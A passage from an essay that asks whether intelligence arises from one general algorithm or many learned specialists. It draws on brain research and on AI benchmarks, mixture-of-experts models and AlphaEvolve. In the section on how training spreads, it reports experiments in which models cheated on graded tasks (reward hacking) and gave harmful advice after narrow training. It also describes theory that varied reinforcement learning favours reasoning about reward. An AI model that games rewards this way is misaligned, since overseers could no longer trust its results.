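Makin and Krakauer propose a more modest explanation, that much of the cortex receives several kinds of input from the start and that losing one strengthens the others. They cite an experiment on mice, whose whiskers each have their own small patch of cortex. After researchers destroyed one whisker's patch, the cells next to it did not switch to that whisker. Some of those cells had responded weakly to it all along, and they responded more strongly after the researchers plucked the other whiskers to make the mice rely on it.

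Echoes and light both carry information about where things are, so a brain area that locates a wall using one might need little change to use the other. Braille is harder to explain this way, because reading with a fingertip has less in common with seeing a room. However, a scan that shows activity in the area during Braille reading doesn't show that the reader needs the area to read.

A single algorithm for the cortex also wouldn't mean that the whole brain runs on one. The LessWrong essay itself divides the brain into six main subsystems, including the hippocampus, which it compares to a database, and the basal ganglia, which it compares to a computer's central processor. A common method of learning can also produce specialised results. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* concludes, with qualifications, both that the mind consists of fairly independent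 units and that one algorithm runs throughout the cortex.

### Faces, words and learned specialists

Brain damage can remove one ability and leave most others intact. People with prosopagnosia can no longer recognise faces, sometimes even their own family's, although many of them still recognise other objects. Other people lose only the ability to read. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* (Fernandes and Kolinsky, 2015) describes the first reported case, published by the neurologist Jules Déjerine in 1892. After damage to the underside of the brain towards the back, a man known as Monsieur C. could not read, but he could still write.

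Such cases show that an adult brain has specialised parts, but not that anybody is born with them. Monsieur C., for example, wasn't born with a part for reading French.

Skill with faces probably comes from both evolution and experience. Newborn babies already turn towards face-like patterns, as Cosmides and Tooby pointed out, so evolution probably supplied part of the skill. At about six months, babies can tell one monkey's face from another, but by nine months most can do this only with human faces, unless they have kept seeing monkeys. A general skill seems to become specialised for the kinds of faces a baby regularly sees. Babies get worse at telling other faces apart as a result, though few people ever notice.

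Reading is a better test because, as Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) point out in *The reading brain*, literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years, so no brain circuit can have evolved for it. Yet people who can read have a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, that responds strongly to written words.

*How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) provides the most informative comparison. The researchers scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. The scanner recorded changes in blood flow while participants looked at strings of letters, faces, houses, tools and chequered patterns. Including the 22 late learners made it possible to separate the effects of reading from the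 other effects of schooling, which would have been mixed together in a comparison of only schooled and unschooled people.

The region responded more strongly to letters in people who read better, and reading skill accounted for nearly half of the variation between people in this response. The link also held among adults who had never gone to school, so learning to read in adulthood is enough to change the region. The letter strings were made-up words, which suggests that the region had learned about combinations of letters and was not simply reacting to meaning. Written sentences also activated spoken-language areas, but only in people who could read them.

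In people who couldn't read, the same region responded to faces and tools. Dehaene and colleagues expected reading to take over some of this territory, and readers did respond slightly less to faces there than non-readers from similar social backgrounds. But the places where each person responded most strongly to faces were unaffected, and only the cortex further out showed a weaker response. Tooby's iron law predicts some loss of this kind, but the loss here is small, and the scans don't show that readers are worse at recognising people.

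People who learn to read may differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Following the same people over time avoids this problem. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year at school. Patches of cortex that responded specifically to words appeared within a few months. In earlier scans, most of this cortex had only a weak preference for tools. The children's responses to faces stayed largely stable. So reading seems to use cortex that isn't yet firmly committed to something else.

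Adult brains can change quickly too. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, studied adults in India who could not read. Women in the north of the country took Hindi lessons for six months and reached about the level of a first-year pupil, according to Scientific American's *For the Illiterate Adult, Learning to Read Produces Enormous Brain Changes*. The lessons changed how the visual cortex and deeper parts of the visual system worked together.

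Learning to read is the best evidence that the brain can build its own specialised problem solvers. The brain did not evolve to read, but it develops a region that does it well. The early stages of learning also fit this account. People in Brazil who learned to read late used a wider network on both sides of the brain, including areas associated with slow, effortful reading, much as young children do before their reading becomes automatic.

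The brain's ability to build its own specialists has limits. The area that recognises written words appears in almost the same place in readers of every script, presumably because that part of the brain already handles detailed shapes and has good connections to the language areas. Readers also depend on other people to teach them and to invent the script. Inventors of writing may have chosen shapes that human vision could already handle, in which case culture explains part of the success. The brain can clearly build a specialist for a new task when it has suitable material and a good teacher, but the example of reading doesn't show how well it would do with a task completely unlike anything its circuits already handle.

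### A network for difficult tasks

A brain with many specialised parts still needs a way to choose which of them to use. The psychologist John Duncan has proposed that a set of regions at the front and towards the back of the brain does much of this choosing. He calls it the multiple-demand network because it becomes active under many different demands.

*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (2020) mentions holding things in memory, switching between tasks, stopping a habitual response, ignoring distractions and solving unfamiliar problems among the many tasks that involve this network. On this account, complex behaviour consists of many simpler steps, and the network selects what each step needs and combines the parts. To cook from a recipe, for example, you have to read a line, find the pan, remember that the oven is on and ignore the instructions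 for tomorrow's dessert. You already have these separate skills, so the difficulty is in using the right one at the right moment.

Duncan tested this kind of control with a task that looks easy, described in *Binet's Error* (2017). Pairs of letters and digits appear in rapid succession. Participants have to report the letters on one side, ignore the digits and switch sides when a certain cue appears. Some people can repeat these instructions correctly and still fail to follow them. Duncan calls this goal neglect, and it is common in patients with damage to the front of the brain.

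Many such patients kept a normal IQ, which had long puzzled scientists because they thought of the frontal lobes as the seat of intelligence. Duncan's explanation was that IQ tests measure a mix of two abilities. *Crystallised intelligence* is acquired knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning doesn't help much, such as finding the missing figure in a grid of geometric patterns. Frontal damage can lower fluid intelligence without affecting crystallised intelligence. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* (2019) reports that damage lowers fluid intelligence particularly when it affects the multiple-demand network. This is stronger evidence than scans alone, since an area can be active without being needed.

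Another finding supports the idea that the network's role is to organise tasks. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (2017) reports that people with lower fluid intelligence make more errors as a new task gains more rules. Extra rules can increase errors even in parts of the task where participants know those rules don't apply. Merely having more instructions to choose from seems to make the relevant ones harder to act on.

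The network closely resembles the fairly general coordinator that a collection of specialists would need. It doesn't look like an algorithm that solves everything by itself, because people with a healthy network and a damaged word area still can't read. There is some doubt about how general the network is. A brain scan measures the combined activity of many cells, so two tasks can activate the same spot while using different cells. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022) also notes that researchers still disagree about whether fluid intelligence is one ability or several.

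### Why scores on different tests go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their head. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in the early twentieth century and summarised it with a single number for each person, the *general factor*, or g. He thought of g as a kind of mental energy.

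Serpico and Frixione say g accounts for about 40% of the variation in test scores. In the simplest case, every test score depends partly on g and partly on something specific to that test. If g accounts for 40% of the variation in each test, any two tests have a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Statisticians work backwards from the correlations to calculate how large a common factor would produce them.

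The correlations are among the most reliable findings in psychology. They could arise because the brain contains one general mechanism that works better in some people than in others, but the calculation would give the same answer if they had a different cause. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed one such cause in their mutualism model, in which separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, which helps the child work out what unfamiliar words mean and gain a still larger vocabulary.

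A simplified version of the model shows how far this can go. Suppose there are ten abilities, and each ends up at the level

xᵢ = Kᵢ + m · (sum of the other nine abilities)

where Kᵢ is the level that ability i would reach without help, and m is how much it gains from each point of another ability. Let the ten values of K vary independently from person to person, so that being gifted in one respect says nothing about the others. With m at only 0.07, any two of the final abilities have a correlation of 0.42. A single factor then accounts for 42% of the variation, about as much as in real tests, although nothing in the model is general.

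The two explanations should lead to different predictions about what happens when someone improves one ability directly. In the mutual-help example, adding one point to a single K raises that ability by about 1.1 points and each of the others by about 0.18. If g were a separate mechanism, training a specific skill could leave g, and therefore the other abilities, unchanged. Practice at one task usually does little for unrelated ones, which counts against strong mutual help. But an effect of 0.18 points would be easy to miss, particularly if it took years to develop.

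Duncan's findings favour a partly general cause, since damage to the multiple-demand network lowers performance on many kinds of new problem. He has even argued that g and the functions of the frontal lobes are the same thing. Both explanations may be partly right. The network could contribute to performance on every difficult test, while vocabulary, arithmetic and reasoning could add to the correlations between test scores by improving one another over many years.

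A more basic reason for caution is that the general factor, g, describes differences between people. If everyone had an identical general learning mechanism, it would cause no differences in test scores, so g would reveal nothing about it. g could also reflect something as broad as childhood health, which affects many separate mechanisms. *Binet's Error* argues, as its full title states, that different mechanisms lie behind the growth of intelligence in childhood and the differences between individuals. Even a complete explanation of why one ten-year-old scores higher than another might therefore not explain how either child came to solve problems. The same caution applies to any general factor in the scores of AI models.

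### How much of the coordinator comes from school

*Executive functions* are the skills of controlling one's own thinking, such as keeping information in mind, resisting impulses and switching between rules. These skills seem to make up much of what the multiple-demand network does. Nearly all the evidence on how they develop comes from children in industrialised countries where everyone goes to school, yet most textbooks treat them as a part of human nature that develops on a fairly fixed schedule.

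For *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave standard tests to 283 children in four groups. In the best-known test, a child sorts cards by one feature, such as colour, then sorts the same cards by another, such as shape. In the usual samples, almost all three-year-olds keep sorting by the first feature, while almost all five-year-olds switch. The table shows how many children over ten failed to switch.

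| Group | Children tested | Schooling | Over ten and did not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 76 | Full, in an industrialised society | None |
| Kunene region of Namibia and Angola | 70 | Good schools in a rural area | 1 of 41 |
| Tsimane people, Bolivia | 73 | Limited, often without a common language with the teacher | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene region | 64 | None | 7 of 20 |

In another test, children had to repeat a list of unrelated words. In the UK, 27 of the 76 children managed more than four words. In the other three groups together, only 7 of 207 did, although the children in those groups were older on average. People can hold roughly four items in working memory without tricks such as silently repeating the list. Kroupin and colleagues therefore suspect that children may pick up these tricks only through schooling or life in a society that schooling has shaped.

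Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the results, because at least 90% of each group could sort the cards by the first rule, and all the children could repeat some words. It is also implausible that the unschooled children lacked self-control in general, since ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which few people would trust a British five-year-old to do. Adults can show the same pattern. In an earlier study of unschooled Kpelle farmers in West Africa, 35% never sorted cards in a second way, despite unlimited time and explanation, and 84% never found a third.

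Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025) presented the abilities behind these tests as more likely to depend on formal schooling than to be innate. But according to the paper itself, researchers have yet to confirm that schooling is the cause. Nobody assigned children to schools at random, and the British children came from families who had volunteered for a university science event. The comparison within Kunene is the most useful because both groups came from the same closely related peoples, but families who send their children to school may still differ from those who don't.

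In an April 2026 reply to the study, *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues argued that tests from Western countries don't validly measure executive functions elsewhere. If so, the study mostly shows that the tests are unsuitable. Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed the data and reached a more favourable view of the tests. Scores generally rose with age in all three rural groups, including the one with no schooling. Among the rural children who attended school, those with higher scores also tended to do better at mathematics and reading, and many of these links remained after Niebaum accounted for years of schooling.

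Niebaum's result shows that the tests measure something real, but the links with mathematics and reading don't show that it is universal. As Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, mathematics and card sorting both involve following arbitrary rules, so the same learned skill could help with both. The rise in scores with age among unschooled children is better evidence that part of what the tests measure is universal. *Executive Function from Observation and Reflection Tool (EFFORT)* (2026) offers another way to look for that part, using reports from adults in seven countries on how children behave in everyday life. Such reports can capture skills that children use in their own surroundings but that an abstract test may miss.

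By the end of the exchange, the two sides were fairly close. Niebaum describes executive functions as both universal and specific to cultures, and Kroupin and colleagues accept a broader definition that includes both. They add that unfamiliar tests can still be useful. A girl who herds animals today may start school next year, and a test of herding skills wouldn't predict how she will cope there.

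If this is right, people are born with some capacity for control but learn many of their methods of using it. The coordinator would then be partly learned, like the word area. A designer who wanted to copy this arrangement might need to supply only a simple coordinator, as long as it could learn better ways of managing the rest of the system.

### One example among many possible designs

The brain shows that a mixture of general learning, learned specialists and a fairly general coordinator can produce human intelligence. It also shows that specialists don't all have to be designed in advance, since nobody designed the word area. But it can't show that other mixtures would fail, because evolution has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, all of them made of living cells.

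Some features of the brain may exist only because it is made of living cells. A parent who reads well can't copy the brain's word area into a child's head, so every child has to build one. A computer can copy a trained solver in seconds. Machines could therefore build far fewer solvers than people do, perhaps with one system training them for millions of others, as in Drexler's example of the fleet of cars. Wiring also constrains the brain. Most cells in the cortex connect to their neighbours, so keeping the cells for reading close together saves space and time. A computer can run every program on the same chip, so the separation of reading and face recognition in the brain is weak evidence about whether a machine would need separate methods for them.

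Researchers disagree about how closely AI should follow the brain. Serpico and Frixione describe one group who think copying it is sensible because it is the only known example of flexible, human-level intelligence. They also cite Hassabis and colleagues, who argue that finding a known AI method in the brain strongly supports its use as one part of an intelligent system. Pei Wang argues that computers and people differ in many basic ways, so a designer needs a reason for every similarity. Wang's rule seems safer, because the brain is good evidence that a method can work but much weaker evidence that it is the only or best one.

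For the same reason, the brain is only weak evidence against a single general algorithm. If such an algorithm needed large amounts of precise memory or very fast step-by-step calculation, it might not have evolved even though it would run well on a computer. Intelligent systems that developed under different constraints would be better evidence about which features are necessary. If they too ended up with a shared way of learning, specialised parts and a coordinator, it would be harder to dismiss the combination as an accident of biology.

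## Whether the abilities of AI models are one thing or many

Language models developed under very different constraints from the brain. They learn mostly by predicting the next word in text, then by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They aren't fully independent evidence about intelligence, because people wrote most of the text they learn from. But researchers can give dozens of tests to a hundred models, or trace how a model's parts process a single word. Both would be much harder with people.

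### One number for each model

If a model's skills all came from one broad ability, a single number should predict how well it does on almost any test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). Their formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into one half, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score 23% and GPT-5 88%.

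The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy, because the researchers chose the capability numbers to fit the same scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images.

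*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 leaderboard data on 96 model configurations (the same model at two reasoning settings counts twice) and twelve benchmarks, four of which resemble paid work. Zhu set a harder test by hiding the scores to be predicted, one of these four benchmarks at a time. A plain average of the other eleven predicted 77% of the variation in the hidden benchmark, and a method using three separate factors predicted 81%. The improvement is small but probably real, although it disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods that fitted the data less well.

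Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes what remains in a similar set of scores after the general factor is removed. The general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the scores. A second component, barely distinguishable from noise, was associated with skill at long computer tasks and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author immediately recognised this list of strengths and weaknesses as a description of Claude.

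### What newer and larger models have in common

In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better because they are older, not because foot size and reading depend on the same ability. Similarly, newer AI models have usually had more computation, more data and better training methods, so they would beat older ones on nearly every test even if all their skills were separate.

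Suppose release date accounts for half of the variation in models' scores on each of twelve tests, and the tests have nothing else in common. Any two tests will then have a correlation of 0.5, and a single component will account for 54% of the total variation, which is more than the general factor accounts for in people.

The correlations between real benchmarks are higher than this. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (such as two programming tests) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. But it warns that comparing models released years apart raises these figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model will score higher than the older one on almost any benchmark.

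In Zhu's analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. To remove the effect of time, Zhu subtracted from every score the part that release date alone would predict. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the sample was so small that the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

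Differences in model size also explain part of the general factor, but probably not all of it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in an earlier collection of scores seems to be a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation between Kearns's tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size. That is still slightly higher than a typical correlation between human mental tests. Some of the remaining correlation could come from better data or training methods, which also improve many skills at once.

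Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has already started to break up. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64% among models released from September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. However, the second group contains only four models. With four models and four tests, the largest component would account for about 60% of the variation on average even if the scores were random, so the fall is very weak evidence that the factor is breaking up.

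Scores on creative tasks also show a general factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' scores across six creative domains, and for 76.8% after an adjustment for reasoning ability. The second figure makes it less likely that creativity scores only measure reasoning. But newer models have much more in common than better reasoning, and the adjustment doesn't remove the effects of those other similarities.

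Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each. The "Claudiness" component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

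A general factor of ability among AI models need not match the human one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty doesn't fit both groups well.

### Mathematics moves from specialists to general models

In July 2024, specialised systems had the best results in olympiad mathematics. Google DeepMind tested two of them on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours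 in total.

A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six new problems, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list gold-medal performance among the year's main developments, but note that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

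Specialised provers stayed useful for a while. In late 2025, Aristotle, the company Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean, proved a version of one of Paul Erdős's open problems by itself. UDN's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing these problems, considered the proof short and relatively easy. Another Erdős problem involved both a general model and a specialised prover. The mathematician Terence Tao gave one step to Gemini Deep Think, the general model, which finished it in ten minutes. Aristotle later translated the full argument into Lean in two or three hours.

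General models led in mathematics in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98%, the highest score possible, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis itself. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that the proof used many ideas people had toyed with but never managed to put together.

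Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself six weeks later. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used an internal version of Claude and wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, which independent groups confirmed within a day. In Alpöge's account, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he chose to combine two ideas that already worked in a much simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

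So even the hardest mathematics doesn't require a system designed only for mathematics. This is weaker evidence that mathematical ability is the same thing as a model's other abilities. Developers train their models heavily on mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and Claude still needed Lean, a narrow program, to verify the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could then struggle to plan a wedding even if it could solve the hardest problems in those fields.

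### Where specialised systems keep an advantage

A chess engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second. A language model that writes out its analysis in words is far slower, although it could run the engine.

Weather forecasting is also awkward for a language model, because writing out the atmospheric data as text would be very inefficient. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, on about forty years of weather records. It starts from roughly 235 million numbers that describe the atmosphere above a million points on the globe, and calculates a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Its forecasts beat those of the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers compared. AlphaFold has a similar advantage over language models with proteins, because its designers built it around the geometry of molecules.

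GraphCast and AlphaFold learned in the same basic way as language models, through many small adjustments to their parameters that reduced their errors, but their designers chose different data, a different goal and a different network structure. These systems are therefore evidence against a single solver for everything, but they are consistent with one learning method producing many specialised solvers.

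General models have begun to compete in some of these fields. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, the protein shells that carry gene therapies, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted. The general model devised a specialised method for this task, so it did not make such methods unnecessary.

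The results in robotics are more surprising. RoboDojo tests how well an AI system can control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. It outscored most systems built specifically to control robots. In its announcement, which Zvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says the model improved even at robotics tasks it had never explicitly trained on.

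This looks like transfer from other skills, although training on related tasks could also have helped. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 29.8% on RoboDojo, even though it came close to Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark (65.5% against 69.9%). If one ability lay behind both skills, two models so close at programming shouldn't be so far apart at controlling a robot.

### How far the effects of training spread

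AI companies are betting heavily that skills learned in training will transfer to other tasks. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the plan as training models on millions of tasks with checkable answers, in thousands of varied environments. The companies hope the models will learn general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite mistakes.

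Training a model in more varied environments may favour general strategies over narrow tricks. If a company spreads 100,000 practice attempts evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If it spreads them over a thousand, the trick has 100. A strategy that works everywhere, such as checking an answer before submitting it, has 100,000 chances in both cases.

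Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which traits reinforcement learning makes more common and explaining why. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is to work out what will earn a reward and do that. *Physics of RL* reached a similar result earlier with a toy model, in which reasoning about reward becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if the model hardly ever does it at first. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

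These predictions are more about ways of working than about knowledge. Checking an answer is useful in both chemistry and law, but it doesn't supply facts such as the melting point of tin or who inherits a house. Varied training could therefore give a model working habits that it uses across subjects, along with separate knowledge of each subject.

Experiments on behaviour have found both wide and narrow transfer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, after which the model began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Good behaviour can spread too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception unrelated to health.

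Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a much narrower effect when they trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model cheated on other graded tasks but behaved as well as usual elsewhere. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers made the request look like a graded task. Apparently, some dispositions can affect everything a network does while others appear only in one kind of situation. These experiments are only indirect evidence about skills, which may not spread in the same way as dispositions.

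The strongest evidence that skills transfer may come from ARC-AGI-3, a test from a foundation that Chollet co-founded. It places a model in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently the model works out what to do. According to a statement by the foundation's Greg Kamradt on OpenAI's launch page, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. This comes close to what Chollet means by learning ability, at least within small artificial worlds.

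Models' slow progress at using ordinary websites suggests instead that their abilities are separate. Patel finds this slowness odd, because checking whether an agent ordered the right item is as easy as checking a program. He mentions several possible causes, including a shortage of good training data with images, but thinks people underrate the difficulty of giving agents practice. A company can let a thousand agents practise on identical copies of a piece of software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept going through its checkout. Somebody therefore has to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of work. If programming skill carried over freely to websites, the lack of practice would matter much less.

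AI models' performance is also uneven on real work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. By mid-2026 the best model, Fable 5, matched a paid professional on 15.8% of them, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test first came out. That is rapid progress, but the best model still fell short of a professional on most projects, even though an OpenAI model had already disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős's in May.

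Ethan Mollick describes testing the newer Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing). From one instruction, it worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public documentation and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick calls it "almost" AGI because it still does important parts of many tasks much worse than people do. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wanted. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that the models' abilities now vary within single tasks as well as between subjects.

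### Specialists inside a single model

Some language models have separate parts whose activity researchers can observe. In an ordinary model, every token (a word or a piece of one) passes through all the main parts of the network. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces one part of a layer with several parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them.

1. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers that represents it in its context.
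2. A small component called the router gives each expert a score for that token.
3. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the result on to the next layer.

Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers, and its router picks two of them for each token. The model contains about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion at a time, so it can store more than an ordinary model that needs the same amount of computation. The router and the experts learn together by predicting the next word, and nobody decides what each expert will do. Training usually includes a penalty that stops the router from sending everything to a few experts.

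In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for the specialisation by subject that the name "expert" suggests, and found little sign of it. The router sent biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers full of formulas to the experts in very similar proportions. It responded more to the form of the text. For example, it often sent the spaces that indent a line of computer code to the same experts.

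Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) found a clearer division in OLMoE, a model that has 64 smaller experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. Some experts handled far more than their share of computer code or scientific papers, and others mostly handled particular kinds of word. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts specialise less because Mistral may have started the model from copies of an ordinary one, so its experts began alike. Specialisation therefore seems to depend on both the model's design and how its training starts. As with brain scans, activity alone is weak evidence of what an expert does, so researchers would have to switch the expert off and see which abilities get worse.

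Goldfeder and colleagues' idea that a broad model can be specialised on the inside fits mixture-of-experts models only loosely. The router chooses experts for each token, not for each query, so one long sentence about a contract may use most of them. This divides the work much more finely than splitting it between a chess engine and a route planner. All tokens also share the parts of each layer that combine information from different words.

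Still, one learning method produced these specialists without anyone designing each one, much as learning to read produces a brain area specialised for written words. The router is a very simple coordinator that selects among experts whose number the designers fixed. It can't add new ones, so a model that lacks a solver after training has to write or train one outside its network.

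## Whether AI systems can already build their own specialists

The simplest solver that a language model can build outside its network is a short program. An assistant asked to multiply two twelve-digit numbers will often write a line of Python, because the line always gives the right product and the model alone may make a mistake. That line is a tiny specialised solver, though it relies mostly on multiplication that Python's developers had already programmed. Since 2023, researchers have tried to get AI systems to build more complex programs, teams of helper agents, newly trained models and the process for building solvers itself.

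### Programs that an automatic test selects

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in Nature in January 2024, was an early success. One of its problems resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The full pack has 81 cards, and a player can lay out at most 20 without making a set. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and nobody knows the maximum. The best layout known before FunSearch had 496 cards. FunSearch found one with 512 by writing a short function that ranks the cards. A simple program then adds the cards in that order, skipping any that would complete a set.

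AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, works on whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe its four-step process.

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any solution.
2. A language model takes some of the better programs found so far and proposes changes to them.
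3. A computer runs each changed program and the evaluator scores the result.
4. The best programs join the collection, along with some that work differently from the leaders, and the process repeats from the second step.

One of the resulting programs multiplies two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Hutter's search algorithm could in principle find such a program too, but would take far too long, whereas a language model proposes changes that already look sensible. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. The approach doesn't depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

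One AI system can build good solvers in several fields, as long as somebody supplies an evaluator to score them. Writing that evaluator can be most of the work. Suppose an engineer wants a program that packs boxes into a lorry, and the evaluator counts the boxes but doesn't check whether they overlap. The highest-scoring program will put all the boxes in the same place. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining what they asked for, because they discovered some of their requirements only when they saw the results.

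### From the rules of a game to a move

An unfamiliar board game allows a more direct test, because researchers can make the solver play against the model that wrote it. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on ten games. The researchers invented four of them so that the model could not have seen them in training. In one invented game, two players take turns marking any empty square of a six-by-six grid, and the first to get four in a row wins.

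1. It plays five games at random and records every position, the legal moves and the result.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules in English, together with these records, and writes the game as a set of Python functions. One function lists the legal moves in a position, another returns the position that follows a given move, and others work out whose turn it is and whether anyone has won.
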